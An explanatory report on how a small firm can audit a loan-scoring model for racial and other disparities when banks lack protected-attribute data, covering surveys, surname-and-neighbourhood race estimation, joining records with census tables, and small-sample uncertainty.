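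| 3 | A random sample of complete records with the model's decisions | The bank explains how it drew the sample, which has well over 1,000 people | Measure larger disparities and explore causes |
| 4 | Records with some columns removed | The bank runs the model before removing anything, and lists what it removed | Measure disparities, but explain them only in part |
| 5 | A synthetic copy | The bank compares its disparities with the real ones | Write and test a script, and look for questions to ask about the real records |

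Noisy counts rank above a sample because they protect applicants better and use everyone's data. But a firm that knows there is a disparity and wants to find its cause may prefer the sample, since counts cannot show which columns are responsible.

If the bank offers only an unchecked synthetic copy, the firm should not treat a small disparity in it as evidence of equal treatment. A large disparity deserves more attention, because the copies that Zaccour and colleagues tested tended to understate disparities. The firm can use a large disparity to argue for a count from the real records. In the EU, a comparison showing that a copy does not match the real records would also help a bank justify using real data on ethnicity under Article 4a of the AI Act.

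## Estimating protected attributes that were never recorded

A bank that never recorded its applicants' race has to ask them for it or estimate it from what it already knows about them.

### Asking people

Asking people their race is usually more accurate than estimating it, and it lets them refuse. But most people don't answer. Osoba and colleagues report that only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have given their race in its voluntary survey. At that rate, a bank with 400 applicants from group B would get answers from about 24 of them.

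A survey can even reverse a disparity if rejected applicants in one group answer less often. In the original loan example, the bank approved 60% of group A and 50% of group B. Suppose it surveys all 1,000 applicants after its decisions, and a quarter of the rejected applicants in group B answer, along with half of everyone else. Among those who answer, the approval rate is still 60% in group A but about 67% in group B.

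| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants who answer | 180 of 360 | 100 of 200 |
| Rejected applicants who answer | 120 of 240 | 50 of 200 |
| Approval rate among those who answer | 60% | 67% |

The survey would suggest that the bank favours group B. The bank knows how many applicants it rejected in total, so it can give rejected applicants' answers more weight, but this removes the error only if the two groups respond in the same way. LinkedIn's statistical correction of its own survey showed the right direction of a disparity but not a reliable size, so the company now combines the survey with estimates.

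The bank should keep the answers away from the people who build the model or approve loans, as LinkedIn does. LinkedIn's software also changes about 5% of the answers by randomised response before each measurement. A small bank could simply store the answers in a separate table that one compliance employee can open, and let the firm's script read it only to produce counts.

### Estimating race from surname and neighbourhood

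The standard method for estimating race in the US is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which came out of health care research. It starts with census figures on the racial makeup of people with a given surname, then adjusts for where the person lives.

Suppose 30% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 70% to group A. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 0.4% of all members of group B and 0.1% of all members of group A, so a member of B is four times as likely to live there as a member of A.

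probability of B = (0.30 × 4) / (0.30 × 4 + 0.70 × 1) = 1.2 / 1.9 ≈ 0.63

Taking the neighbourhood into account raises the estimate from 30% to 63%. Even with the factor of four, group B can still be a minority in the neighbourhood. If B made up 10% of the whole population, it would make up only about 31% of this neighbourhood.

The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race, which is not quite true, since relatives with the same surname often live near one another. The census list also leaves out rare surnames. In *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) estimate that about 10% of Americans have an unlisted surname, and handle these names by comparing them with similar listed ones. Another version of the method, BIFSG, also uses first names.

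### Two ways to use the estimates

An auditor can assign each person to the more likely group or weight each person by their probability of belonging to each group. An applicant with a 63% chance of belonging to group B counts as one person in B under the first method, and as 0.63 of a person in B and 0.37 in group A under the second.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains why both methods can give the wrong disparity. In its examples, two neighbourhoods have 100 applicants each. Group A makes up 70% of the richer neighbourhood and 30% of the poorer one, and the auditor estimates race from neighbourhood alone. The first two rows below show these examples, and the other two apply the same calculation to different lending patterns. Each gap is group A's approval rate minus group B's, in percentage points.

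| Approval in the richer area | Approval in the poorer area | True gap | Gap with assignment | Gap with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 100%, B 100% | A 0%, B 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| A 70%, B 80% | A 20%, B 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| A 80%, B 60% | A 40%, B 20% | 36 | 48 | 19 |
| A 60%, B 40% | A 60%, B 40% | 20 | 8 | 3 |

Assignment treats the two neighbourhoods as the two groups. In the first row, the 30 approved members of B in the richer area count as A, and the 30 rejected members of A in the poorer area count as B, so a gap of 40 points is measured as 100. In the last row, the neighbourhoods have little effect on approval, so the labelling errors mostly mix the groups and hide the gap.

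Weighting gives everyone in a neighbourhood the same probability, so it cannot show whether the bank treats neighbours from A and B differently. Its estimate of the gap is exact in the first row, where the bank treats them alike. It understates the gap when members of A do better than their neighbours in B, and overstates it when they do worse. With surnames added, only people who share both a surname and a neighbourhood get the same probability, but the method still cannot show whether the bank treats those people differently.

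Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that included the applicant's race. Assignment overstated the gaps between white and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them. Most people lived in areas where white applicants did better than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, as in the third row of the table.

Auditors often assign a person to a group only when the probability exceeds a threshold, and drop everyone else. When Chen and colleagues raised this threshold from 50% to 90%, they had to drop 63% of applicants instead of 6.5%, and the overstatement grew.

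Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They prove that assignment always shrinks a gap within a single area, provided that names reveal nothing more about the outcome once race is known:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of those labelled A who belong to B − share of those labelled B who belong to A)

If these shares were 20% and 30%, the auditor would measure only half the gap. The two results are compatible because labelling errors shrink the measured gap within each area, while differences between areas can enlarge the overall measured gap.

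*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) found both effects in data on 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had stated their race when they registered. It matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for people of the same age and sex in the same postcode. Premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters. Misclassifying voters' race would alone have reduced this gap to $1.71, but the gap measured with estimated race was $3.42 because the errors were also related to local premiums. For Asian voters, the gap shrank from $2.04 to $1.77.

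### Correcting the estimates

Instead of weighting people, the auditor can use regression to calculate how much the approval rate changes as the probability of belonging to group B rises. With two neighbourhoods, this means dividing the difference in their approval rates by 0.4, the difference in group B's share. In the last row of the table, the approval rates are 54% and 46%, so the result is 8 / 0.4 = 20 points, which is the true gap.

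But in the first row, the same calculation gives 250 points, which is impossible. Regression assumes that surname and neighbourhood have no link to approval except through race. A loan model that uses income breaks this assumption, because people in richer neighbourhoods earn more.

In *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) suggest leaving out the neighbourhood or taking account of income when estimating race. They tested their approach on partly simulated data based on mortgage applications in Los Angeles. The typical error in the disparate impact ratio between Black and white applicants fell from 0.106 with ordinary weighting to 0.022 with their approach.

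*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and Goldin, 2023) offers a correction called BIRDiE. It allows the neighbourhood to affect the outcome, and assumes only that surnames don't affect it among people of the same race in the same place. For North Carolina voters, it reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. BIRDiE is probably the best starting point for a lender, because a neighbourhood's wealth is much more likely than a surname to affect loan approval directly.

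### Uses by regulators and companies

The US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, used BISG to look for discrimination in car loans, where lenders generally cannot ask about race. Its analysis supported a 2013 case against the lender Ally that cost the company $98 million. Critics, including members of Congress, objected to basing such penalties on estimated race.

The CFPB has since given up this kind of enforcement. It told Congress in spring 2026 that it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Its rule against tests based on effects alone came into force on 21 July, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports.

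States may still give lenders a reason to test. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict rules against discrimination, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reports that California's legislature has also passed a bill to step up enforcement. In insurance, Xin and colleagues note that a draft testing framework in Colorado and official guidance in New York both allow for estimates of race.

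In 2022, Meta settled a lawsuit from the US housing department by agreeing to measure and reduce racial disparities in its advertising. LinkedIn uses BISG with weighting. It also tested first names, but they brought no meaningful improvement.

### Accuracy by group

BISG labels about 85% of Florida voters correctly, according to *STRATA* (2025), but it does much worse for some groups than for others. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested the version that also uses first names on voters in six southern states. The table compares the share of each group labeled correctly in that test with the share calculated from the counts in Xin and colleagues.

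| Group | Women, six states | Men, six states | Both sexes, North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90.6% | 91.9% | 91.0% |
| Black | 77.8% | 76.0% | 64.7% |
| Hispanic | 79.0% | 85.8% | 79.5% |
| Asian | 55.2% | 64.8% | 56.9% |

Xin and colleagues correctly labelled only 13% of people outside these four groups. They also missed more Black voters than Dasanaike did, probably in part because they used postcode areas, while Dasanaike used individual census blocks. A bank should therefore use the full address if it can.

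The lower accuracy for Asian and Hispanic women is partly due to surname changes at marriage. When a woman takes the surname of a husband of another race, the method is likely to assign her to his group. Dasanaike examined women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and shared it with a partner of another race. Using their previous surnames instead of their current ones raised the share labelled correctly from 10.9% to 50.6% for Hispanic women and from 13.5% to 40.1% for Asian women. A bank that already records previous names could do the same.

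These errors distort a disparity only if the mislabelled women have different outcomes from others in their group. Suppose 13% of Asian women have the surname of a husband of another race, and the method gives them an average probability of 10% of being Asian, compared with 60% for other Asian women. If the bank approves the women with these surnames 10 percentage points more often than other Asian women, Dasanaike's formula implies that weighting would understate the approval rate of Asian women by about one percentage point. An error of that size matters little if the gap between groups is large, but it could hide or create a small one.

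The effect can be much larger when women who marry outside their group differ sharply from others. Among Asian voters, BIRDiE nearly doubled the estimated gap in party support between men and women, because its assumption about surnames does not hold for women who marry outside their group.

### Objections

Assigning each person to a single group gets many people wrong. Weighting people by their probability of belonging to each group avoids labelling anyone, and its errors can partly cancel out in the totals. When Chasalow and colleagues used both methods to estimate the racial make-up of Florida's voters, assignment overstated the white share by 5.8 percentage points, while weighting understated it by 1.4. But a more accurate estimate of group sizes does not guarantee an accurate estimate of the disparity between groups, and no version of the method is reliable enough for decisions about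 individuals.

Another objection is that people have not consented to these estimates. A bank could estimate the race of someone who deliberately left the survey question blank. LinkedIn tries to limit the harm by calculating probabilities only when it needs them and deleting them after use. This makes it harder to reuse the estimates for another purpose, such as excluding people from an offer, but it is not a substitute for consent. A bank should at least tell applicants about the estimates and leave out those who object. In the EU, it would probably also need an exception to the ban on using sensitive data.

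The categories also do not apply well across countries. BISG depends on the US census and its official racial groups. Osoba and colleagues note that in Europe the relevant differences may be migration status, religion, or Roma or African descent, depending on the country. The US categories are also changing, with a 2024 revision adding a Middle Eastern or North African group that federal agencies must adopt by March 2029.

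Chasalow and colleagues partly solve this problem by replacing census surname tables with lists of typical names for each group, which experts or a language model can write. Their method performed well at estimating religious sect in Lebanon's voter register and at distinguishing Chinese from Japanese residents in the 1900 US census. It still works best with data on where each group lives. It also does not determine which groups an audit should compare, so a firm with European clients would need to agree on those groups with the bank and the people affected.

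### When a small firm can use the method

The method suits a US lender that has names and addresses, many applicants and no records of race. The software is free, and the lender can run it itself. The main drawback is that the method needs more applicants. To estimate a gap to within 5 percentage points in the two-neighbourhood example, an auditor would need about 1,500 applicants with recorded race, but about 9,600 with regression on estimated probabilities. The method needs fewer applicants where surnames distinguish the groups well.

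The firm should also test the estimates on people whose race the bank knows. *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) found that the accuracy of BISG and its machine learning alternatives varies substantially between states, so the firm should not rely on published figures alone. These people could come from the voluntary survey or from the bank's mortgage customers, whose race it has to ask about. In the six states that Dasanaike studied, the bank may also be able to match applicants to voter records, if state law allows this use. None of these groups is a random sample of applicants, so the bank should check whether their incomes and approval rates are similar to those of other applicants.

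With a labelled subsample, the bank can make four checks:

1. Group people by their estimated probability. Among those with estimates near 63%, about 63% should say they belong to group B. With 400 people in a band, this share is accurate to about 5 percentage points.
2. Repeat the comparison separately for women and men, and for each area with enough people.
3. Among people with similar estimates, check whether members of A get more approvals than members of B.
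4. Within each true group, check whether approvals fall as the estimated probability of B rises.

The last two checks come from *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023). If the answer to both is yes and the probabilities are accurate, the true gap lies between the weighted estimate and the regression estimate. In the third row of the neighbourhood table, the two estimates are 19 and 120 points, and the true gap is 36. The range is correct but very wide because neighbourhood strongly affects approval.

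In the second row, members of A get fewer approvals than their neighbours in B, so the third check fails. Weighting gives a gap of 18 points and regression gives 115, both above the true gap of 10, so the firm should not present the two estimates as limits on the true gap. Elzayn and colleagues also warn against relying only on the labelled people when there are few of them, since their method uses the labels to check the estimates and the full dataset to measure the gap.

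If the estimates fail the first check and the bank has enough labels in each group, it can adjust the estimates to match the labelled answers, then test them again on people it did not use for the adjustment. If it has too few labels for any of these checks, it can still use a large estimated gap as a reason to collect more answers, but a small gap is not evidence of equal treatment.

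## Joining company records with census data

A bank may have recorded its applicants' occupations but not their race. Many national censuses show the racial makeup of each occupation, so the loan-scoring firm could combine the two sources to estimate approval rates by race. Unlike surname-based estimates, this method does not require names or addresses. Ramineni and colleagues suggest it for such a bank and note that the UK's statistics office offers customisable tables from the 2021 census. Some countries, such as France, do not ask about race in their census, so the method cannot measure racial disparities there.

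Statisticians have long combined surveys in this way. *Statistical Matching using Fractional Imputation* (2015) describes the practice, also called data fusion, as a missing data problem, because no single dataset contains all the variables of interest. Joined synthetic data are artificial records that contain both the bank's columns and the census columns.

### Why two tables are not enough

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans. The bank knows how many it approved in each occupation, and the census shows what share of each occupation belongs to group B. Assume for now that the census shares also hold for the applicants.

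| Occupation | Applicants | Approved, from the bank's records | Members of group B, from the census share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 500 | 200 (40%) | 300 (60%) |
| Office | 500 | 400 (80%) | 100 (20%) |

Group A has 600 applicants, group B has 400, and the bank approved 600 people in total. But neither source shows how many of the approved applicants belong to group B. The 200 approved manual workers could all be in group A, all be in group B, or be split between the two in any way. Every row below fits both sources exactly.

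| Within each occupation | Manual workers approved | Office workers approved | All applicants approved | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank approves nobody in B | A 100%, B 0% | A 100%, B 0% | A 100%, B 0% | 0 |
| A does better | A 55%, B 30% | A 85%, B 60% | A 75%, B 38% | 0.50 |
| Both groups do equally well | A 40%, B 40% | A 80%, B 80% | A 67%, B 50% | 0.75 |
| B does better | A 25%, B 50% | A 78%, B 90% | A 60%, B 60% | 1.00 |
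| The bank approves as many of B as possible | A 0%, B 67% | A 75%, B 100% | A 50%, B 75% | 1.50 |

The two sources therefore allow any ratio from 0 to 1.5. The firm can calculate this range in a spreadsheet. For each occupation, it needs the number of applicants, the number approved and the number in group B:

lowest possible number of approved applicants in B = approved + group B − applicants, or 0 if this is negative

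highest possible number = approved or group B, whichever is smaller

Among office workers, the bank approved at least 400 + 100 − 500 = 0 applicants from group B and at most 100. Among manual workers, the limits are 0 and 200. Across both job types, the bank therefore approved between 0 and 300 of the 400 applicants in group B, and the remaining approvals went to group A. Statisticians call these limits Fréchet bounds. The lower limit for a job type exceeds zero only when the bank approves more applicants with that job type than there are in group A.

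More data of the same kind would not help, because even with a million applicants in the same proportions, the ratio could be anything from 0 to 1.5. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2021) proved in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that this is a general problem. Without further assumptions, two such sources determine the difference in approval rates only if, in every occupation, either all the applicants belong to one group or all get the same decision.

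### Assuming equal treatment within an occupation

To get a single answer, analysts usually assume that race and approval are unrelated among people in the same occupation, an assumption called conditional independence. The firm can then multiply the two shares within each occupation. Among manual workers, 60% belong to group B and the bank approves 40%, so 0.60 × 0.40 = 24% are approved members of B, or 120 people. Among office workers, the figure is 0.20 × 0.80 = 16%, or 80 people. In total, 200 of the 400 applicants in group B are approved, or 50%. Group A gets the other 400 approvals among 600 applicants, or 67%, so the ratio of B's approval rate to A's is 0.75.

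The firm can get the same result without artificial records by giving every manual worker a 60% probability of belonging to group B and every office worker a 20% probability, then weighting people by these probabilities, as with surname-based estimates. Joined records are mainly convenient for fairness software that requires a column for race.

The assumption excludes unequal treatment within an occupation. But the firm's model also uses savings, so if manual workers in group B have saved less than those in group A, the model will probably approve fewer of them. In the second row of the table, the real ratio is 0.50, but the calculation would still give 0.75.

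The figure of 0.75 is the ratio that differences in occupation would produce if the groups did equally well within each occupation. A low ratio is therefore a good reason to ask the bank for real data on race, but a ratio close to 1 is not evidence of equal treatment, since there may still be bias within occupations.

Analysts rely heavily on the assumption of conditional independence, which is often false. *An Efficient Approach for Statistical Matching of Survey Data* (2021) acknowledges that the assumption fails in most cases but that it is generally difficult to do anything else. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) gives an example from a survey in which the assumption implied that 21.2% of people gave a particular pair of answers, when 28.0% actually did. The two separate tables could not have revealed this error, because they were equally consistent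 with both figures.

### Tests on three public datasets

Ramineni and colleagues tested joined data on the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit datasets, which cover income, reoffending and credit risk. These contain complete records, so the researchers could compare their estimates with the real disparities:

1. They set aside 30% of the records as real test data.
2. They split the remaining records by column. The "external" half contained the protected attributes and other demographic data, as a census might. The "internal" half contained the other columns, as a company's records might. The two halves shared one linking variable.
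3. They trained a decision tree on the internal columns, so the model never saw the protected attributes.
4. They joined the two halves using only the linking variable, ran the model on the joined data, and compared the disparities with those in the real test data.

They used three methods to join the halves.

| Method | How it builds the records | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Independence given overlap | Averages the two halves' figures for the linking variable, then draws the other columns of each half separately among people with the same value | The other columns of the two halves are unrelated among people with the same value |
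| Marginal preservation | Keeps the figures of one half and draws the missing columns from people in the other half with the same value | The same |
| Latent naive Bayes | Sorts people into hidden types, then draws every column separately within each type | All columns are unrelated among people of the same type |

The first two methods are almost identical when the halves agree on the linking variable. Latent naive Bayes can produce a relationship between race and approval within an occupation, but the two halves contain no evidence of whether it is real.

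Each dataset had two alternative linking variables, which gave six pairs of halves and 18 joined datasets. Ramineni and colleagues calculated the disparate impact ratio, the equal opportunity difference and the average odds difference for two protected attributes in each joined dataset. Of the 108 measures, 35 were within 0.02 of the real value and 66 were within 0.05.

The next table shows the errors in the disparate impact ratio. For comparison, the researchers also created a dataset in which all columns were unrelated and a synthetic copy using a CTGAN generator fitted to complete records. The dataset with unrelated columns shows almost no disparity, so its error is roughly the difference between the real ratio and 1.

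| Dataset and attribute | Six joined datasets | Unrelated columns | Synthetic copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.002 to 0.162 | 0.669 | 0.048 |
| Adult, race | 0.063 to 0.144 | 0.390 | 0.003 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.000 to 0.057 | 0.211 | 0.212 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.016 to 0.079 | 0.138 | 0.351 |
| German Credit, sex | 0.015 to 0.068 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| German Credit, age | 0.170 to 0.218 | 0.195 | 0.199 |

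In the Adult and COMPAS data, the joined datasets came much closer to the real ratio than unrelated columns did. But for age in the German Credit data, the error was about as large as the disparity. The real ratio was around 0.8, while the joined data probably showed people aged 25 or under doing about as well as older people. The linking variables there were housing and property, which may contain too little information about age.

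The linking variable probably explains much of the success elsewhere. In the Adult data, this variable was either marital status or whether the person was a spouse, and both are closely related to sex and income. In COMPAS, it was one of two risk scores, which are predictions of reoffending or violence. No census records such a score, so the COMPAS results are weak evidence for a method that depends on census data.

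The test was also easier than a real audit because both halves came from the same dataset. They used the same definitions and described the same population, so they differed only slightly, by chance. Ramineni and colleagues acknowledge that they only simulated separate sources and suggest trying real public data next.

The paper also reports that the joined data closely resembled the real data overall, but overall similarity is a poor guide to disparities. In comparisons of the tables for pairs of columns, the joined versions of German Credit had an average similarity of 0.926 out of 1, while data with entirely unrelated columns scored 0.920.

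### Ranges instead of a single estimate

An auditor who does not want to assume conditional independence can report the full range of possible disparities. Ramineni and colleagues did this in a follow-up paper for cases with three yes-or-no variables, such as high savings, office work and membership of group B. These variables can combine in eight ways, and the two sources leave only two of the eight probabilities free to vary. The researchers tried 100 values for each, which gave up to 10,000 possible populations, and calculated the disparity in each population.

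In all 25,000 simulated cases, the range contained the true disparity, but it was usually too wide to be useful. For the difference in approval rates, the average width was 0.57 (for example, a range from −0.40 to 0.17). For the disparate impact ratio, it was 1.83, even with ratios above 5 excluded.

Ramineni and colleagues also used the average of all the possible values as a single estimate, which they describe as reasonably accurate in most cases. For the difference in approval rates, its average error was only −0.002, but this is because individual errors, which had a spread of 0.15 in either direction, mostly cancelled out over thousands of cases. A firm that audits one bank can't rely on that. Even a method that always reported no disparity would have an average error near zero if the simulated disparities favoured each group equally often, as seems likely.

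A range can still settle the question when the linking variable is informative. In a simplified version of the Adult data, with marital status as the link, every possible ratio between women and men was below 0.8. (For the German Credit data, the follow-up reports errors of 0.190 and 0.178 for sex, but the first paper gives the same figures for age, so one of the labels is probably wrong.)

Kallus and colleagues had earlier derived formulas for these ranges that also work with more detailed linking variables, and methods to allow for chance errors in small samples. They tested both on 14,903 US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, from people with incomes of up to $100,000. They hid the applicants' race and linked the applications to a larger file by county, income or both. All the ranges contained the real gap in approval rates, but they also contained zero, so an auditor could not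 have told which group did better. Using income as well as county barely narrowed the ranges.

The researchers then tried a milder assumption than conditional independence. Using only income to link the two datasets, they assumed that the racial makeup of approved applicants, and of rejected ones, changes only gradually as income rises. They could then conclude that white applicants did at least about as well as Black applicants, but the size of any gap remained very unclear.

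Their other test, which was more encouraging, used a model that recommends a high or low dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, and 4,891 patients whose correct dose was known. Kallus and colleagues measured how often the model recommended a high dose to patients who needed one. They used genetic factors as the link because these are closely related to both race and the correct dose. The range showed that, among patients who needed a high dose, Asian patients were less likely than others to be recommended one. When they added current medications, the range also showed that Black patients were more likely than others to be recommended one. They still couldn't tell whether the model favored white or Black patients in this comparison.

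In both tests, the file that contained race came from the same source as the decisions, so the results show how informative a link has to be, but not whether a real census table would match a company's records.

### How a firm can narrow the range

The best way to narrow the range is to use a more informative link. Suppose the bank approved 10% of manual workers and 90% of office workers, and group B made up 90% of the manual workers and 10% of the office workers. The ratio would then have to be between 0 and 0.25, which would be clear evidence of a disparity without assuming anything about how the bank treated the groups within each occupation.

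Few banks will have such extreme figures, but the firm can divide occupations more finely, or combine occupation with region if the census provides such a table. If the figures are accurate, this can narrow the range and never widens it, but figures for small categories are less certain. The bank may also have to sort free-text job titles into the census categories, and mistakes in sorting can weaken the link.

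The firm can also work out how much unequal treatment within occupations would change its conclusion. The next table shows this for the original example. Each row limits the gap between the two groups' approval rates within each occupation.

| Largest gap allowed within an occupation | Possible ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 percentage points (conditional independence) | 0.75 |
| 5 points | 0.70 to 0.81 |
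| 10 points | 0.64 to 0.87 |
| 20 points | 0.55 to 1.00 |
| No limit | 0 to 1.50 |

A gap of 5 points in favour of group B would lift the ratio above 0.8, and a gap of 20 points would lift it to 1. If the bank considers a 20-point gap implausible, it should accept that group B probably does worse overall. The table does not show which limit is realistic, so the bank needs some evidence from people whose race and decision are both known.

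Even a small sample of such people can help. *Categorical Data Fusion Using Auxiliary Information* (2015) calls this extra data "glue" and explores its value with a survey by the publisher HarperCollins. The researchers randomly split 3,567 complete responses into two halves, then removed the question on reading hours from one half and the question on e-book reader ownership from the other. With the remaining data, they could only narrow the share of people with each combination of answers to a range of about 16 or 17 percentage points, so they concluded that glue could help a lot.

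The loan-scoring firm could use a bank's voluntary survey of its applicants to join the company records with the census data. If the people who answer resemble those who don't, the firm can use their answers to estimate the gap within each occupation. It can then use the bank's full records to calculate the overall ratio.

### Joined data compared with synthetic copies

The results for joined data look much better than those for synthetic copies, though differences between the studies probably explain much of the contrast. Many of the joined datasets gave estimates within 0.02 of the real disparity, while Zaccour and colleagues found that fewer than a tenth of the estimates from synthetic copies were reliable. This is surprising because only the synthetic copies start from complete records.

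Ramineni and colleagues reported the size of the average error, while Zaccour and colleagues counted how many estimates fell inside a confidence interval. In the larger dataset used by Zaccour and colleagues, sampling error alone would give an interval of only about 0.01 on either side of the real difference, so an error of 0.02 could count as a failure, even though it would look small in the study by Ramineni and colleagues.

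Joining also changes less of the data than using a generator does. Marginal preservation can keep the company's columns exactly as they are, so the model makes its decisions on realistic applicants, and only the protected attribute and other external columns are uncertain. A generator has to recreate every relationship between columns, including those the model depends on. Joined data had a further advantage in the tests because the links were informative and the halves matched.

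In the first paper's direct comparison, the CTGAN copy did worse than all the joined datasets on the disparate impact ratio in COMPAS, but better than all of them for race in Adult. Ramineni and colleagues used CTGAN's default settings, and other generators may do better. In *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, Yuan and Wang (2025) tested a generator designed to preserve tables of selected columns while adding noise for privacy. They compared its copies with real data from Adult, COMPAS and a diabetes dataset, and concluded that such copies can support meaningful fairness evaluations. In their proposal, the auditor receives the complete records, immediately makes a synthetic copy and discards the originals.

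The two kinds of synthetic data solve different problems, so a firm will rarely have to choose between them.

| | Synthetic copy | Joined synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| When it is useful | Someone has complete records but cannot share them | Nobody has recorded the protected attribute together with the decisions |
| Who can make it | The data holder, or an auditor it trusts with the records | Anyone with the company's records and a suitable public table |
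| Main source of error | The generator weakens or loses relationships, especially in small groups | The sources do not show how group and decision are related within an occupation |
| Effect of more records | Can make the generator more accurate | Reduces chance errors but leaves the range of possible disparities |
| How to check the disparity | The data holder compares the copy with the real records | Someone collects the protected attribute for a sample of applicants |

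Joined data may be less private than the word "synthetic" suggests. With marginal preservation, the company's half of each artificial record can be an exact copy of a real applicant's details, with a randomly drawn race attached. The firm should therefore treat these records as customer data. The bank can avoid this by sending only the numbers of applicants and approvals in each occupation, which are all the firm needs to calculate the ratio and its range.

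### What a test with real census data would have to show

A census covers the whole population, but a bank's applicants may be younger, richer or more likely to live near a branch. As Kallus and colleagues note, the racial makeup within each occupation needs to be the same in both sources. The mix of occupations can differ, because the firm can use the bank's own figures for occupation. For example, manual workers could make up half of the applicants and only a quarter of the population.

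Suppose that 60% of all manual workers belong to group B, but only 40% of the manual workers who apply to this bank do. If the bank treats both groups equally within each occupation, the real ratio is 0.85, but the firm would calculate 0.75 from the census. The firm would then report that the bank's ratio is below 0.8 when it is higher. The range from 0 to 1.5 would also be unreliable, because it depends on the same census shares.

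The follow-up by Ramineni and colleagues tested mismatched sources, and its estimates barely got worse. But it measured the mismatch only in the linking variable, such as a difference in the share of applicants who are manual workers, and did not report how the results changed when the racial makeup within each occupation differed.

US mortgage lenders would be good subjects for a more realistic test, because they have to ask applicants about race. Researchers could hide the answers, estimate the disparity from the lender's other records and a published census table, then compare the estimate with the truth. Kallus and colleagues point out that public sources already show racial makeup by location and by income. A convincing test would have to meet several conditions:

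- The researchers choose the linking variable before they see the results, and use only variables that both the lender and the census record.
- They report the racial makeup of each category among applicants and in the census, so that readers can see how much error comes from the mismatch.
- They measure the real gap in approval rates within each category, which shows how far conditional independence is from the truth.
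- The estimates are clearly more accurate than simply assuming there is no disparity. The joined data failed this test for age in German Credit.
- The method identifies the disadvantaged group correctly at many lenders, including some that treat people in the same category unequally.
- The calculated ranges contain the real disparity even when the census is several years old.

If the estimates were accurate only at lenders with small gaps within each category, a firm would need to know the size of its own gaps before trusting the method. To measure them, it would need race data for at least a sample of its applicants.

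## When there are too few records

Even if a bank records every protected attribute and lets the loan-scoring firm run any count it wants, there may still be too few applicants for a conclusive audit. The firm can then wait for more applicants, use statistical methods that extract more information from small samples, or add records from other sources.

### How far chance can move a result

Suppose a small bank uses the model on 400 applicants from group A and 40 from group B, and approves 60% and 50% of them. The statistical parity difference is −10 percentage points. Its standard error, which is roughly the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

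√(0.60 × 0.40 / 400 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 40) = √(0.00060 + 0.00625) ≈ 0.083

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed difference, from about −26 to +6 points. Intervals calculated this way contain the true difference in about 95% of samples. The bank's figures are therefore compatible with anything from a severe disadvantage for group B to a slight advantage. The disparate impact ratio is 0.83, with an interval from about 0.61 to 1.15.

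In group B, 20 people were rejected. If the records cover all of the bank's applicants and not just a sample, the gap of 10 points is an exact description of its past decisions. The interval matters when the bank wants to know how the model will treat future applicants.

The table shows the interval for the same approval rates in banks of different sizes.

| Applicants in A | Applicants in B | 95% interval for the difference |
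|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | −38 to +18 points |
| 400 | 40 | −26 to +6 points |
| 2,000 | 200 | −17 to −3 points |
| 600 | 400 | −16 to −4 points |

The smaller group causes most of the uncertainty. With 40 people in group B, adding any number of applicants to group A would narrow the interval by less than a percentage point at each end. Measures that depend on the true outcome need even more data, because they use only some of the applicants. If 24 of the 40 would repay, the interval for an equal opportunity difference of −10 points would run from about −29 to +9 points.

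The firm can work out before an audit how many people it needs. Auditors often aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the gap is real. For approval rates of 60% and 50%, the number of people needed in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.10² ≈ 385

Detecting a gap of 20 percentage points would take about 95 people per group, and detecting a gap of 5 points would take about 1,530. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

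With 400 applicants in one group and 40 in the other, an audit would detect a true gap of 10 points only about 23% of the time. About 11% of the time, group B would appear to do better, the kind of reversal that Zaccour and colleagues saw in their small samples. A small bank that reports "no significant difference" may have had too little data to find one. It should publish the confidence interval for the gap, so that readers can see which gap sizes the data rule out.

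### Groups within groups

A model can treat women and group B acceptably on average and still disadvantage women in group B. Checking for this requires splitting an already small group. Suppose 8 of the 40 applicants in group B are women and the bank approves 2 of them. Their approval rate is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 65%.

That interval comes from an exact method, which most statistics software includes. The simpler formula above is unreliable for very small groups. If the bank approved none of the eight women, the formula would give a standard error of zero, as if the rate were known perfectly. The exact interval would run from 0% to 37%.

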